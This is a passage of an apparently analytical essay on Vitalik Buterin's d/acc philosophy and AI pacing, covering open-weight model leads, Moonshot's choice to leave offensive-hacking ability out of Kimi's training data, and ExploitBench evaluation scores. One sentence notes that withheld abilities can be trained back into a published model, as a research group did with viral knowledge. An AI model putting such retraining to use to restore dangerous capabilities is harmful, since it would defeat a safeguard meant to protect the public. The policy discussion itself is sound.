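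The conflict is clearest in Plan C, where the lead is also the time available for safety work. Suppose the careful companies are 12 months ahead and open-weight developers cut that lead to four. The careful companies lose eight months they could have spent making their AI safe, and they have a stronger reason to race. Buterin might reply that nobody should rely on that lead, which is a fair answer to Alexander but doesn't make the open models less dangerous.

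In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz titled his section on Buterin's reply "Maybe you should stop", but he strongly favours preventing distillation. He warned that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. His position shows that someone can want AI companies to stop without wanting others to catch up with them.

To reconcile openness with safety, Buterin favors limiting what a model can do instead of who can use it. In October 2026 he backed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave high-level offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP, he argued that discriminating between uses is much less serious than discriminating between users. He feared that identity checks and intrusive surveillance would follow, with people's credentials and nationality determining which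 models they can use. He also wanted people to have time to review old code and prove new code correct before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive.

This case best fits Buterin's own test, because he praised Moonshot for holding back a dangerous ability. Withholding an ability also suits an open-weight model, since its developer can choose what to teach it but can't control who uses it. Buterin gave up nothing by approving of the choice, though Moonshot may have lost some customers by making it.

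It is harder to tell how much protection such omissions provide. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. K3 may have scored lower partly because it was a weaker model overall. It still did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model until June, so open models were getting better at hacking. Someone with the published model could also try to train the missing abilities back in, as Esvelt's group did with an open model and knowledge about viruses.

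Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox" for people more worried about superintelligence. It would keep different parts of a model in different jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of it. This would avoid both a monopoly and an irreversible release. But a model split between countries would presumably run more slowly, and it could run only if the countries cooperated.

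### Do other people who use the label hold back?

Buterin's record shows that a believer in d/acc can argue for slower AI, but it doesn't show that d/acc led him to do so. He already feared superintelligence when he wrote his first essay, so he may have been just as cautious without d/acc. He has also funded the accelerating half of the idea, directing $40 million to secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP. Funding defences is valuable, but it doesn't require opposing any AI development.

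To show that the label restrains people, an adopter would have to turn down something they wanted. Clifford, the best-known adopter after Buterin, joined Anthropic instead. He may soon ask governments to slow frontier AI, because Anthropic wants laws that would do so, but that wouldn't show that the label restrains him, since it would be part of his job.

Some of the strongest support for pacing AI has come from people inside the frontier companies. More than 1,100 signed the statement on pacing automated development, and some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan. We can't tell from their signatures what they think of d/acc, and signing a statement while continuing to build the models falls well short of SURA. But they still asked for restraint, and their request didn't depend on accepting Buterin's programme.

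Support for pacing would be better evidence about d/acc if it came from d/acc funds and startups at their own expense. For instance, a company that sells AI security tools could refuse a paid contract to help train a frontier model and explain that the work would strengthen attackers more than defenders.
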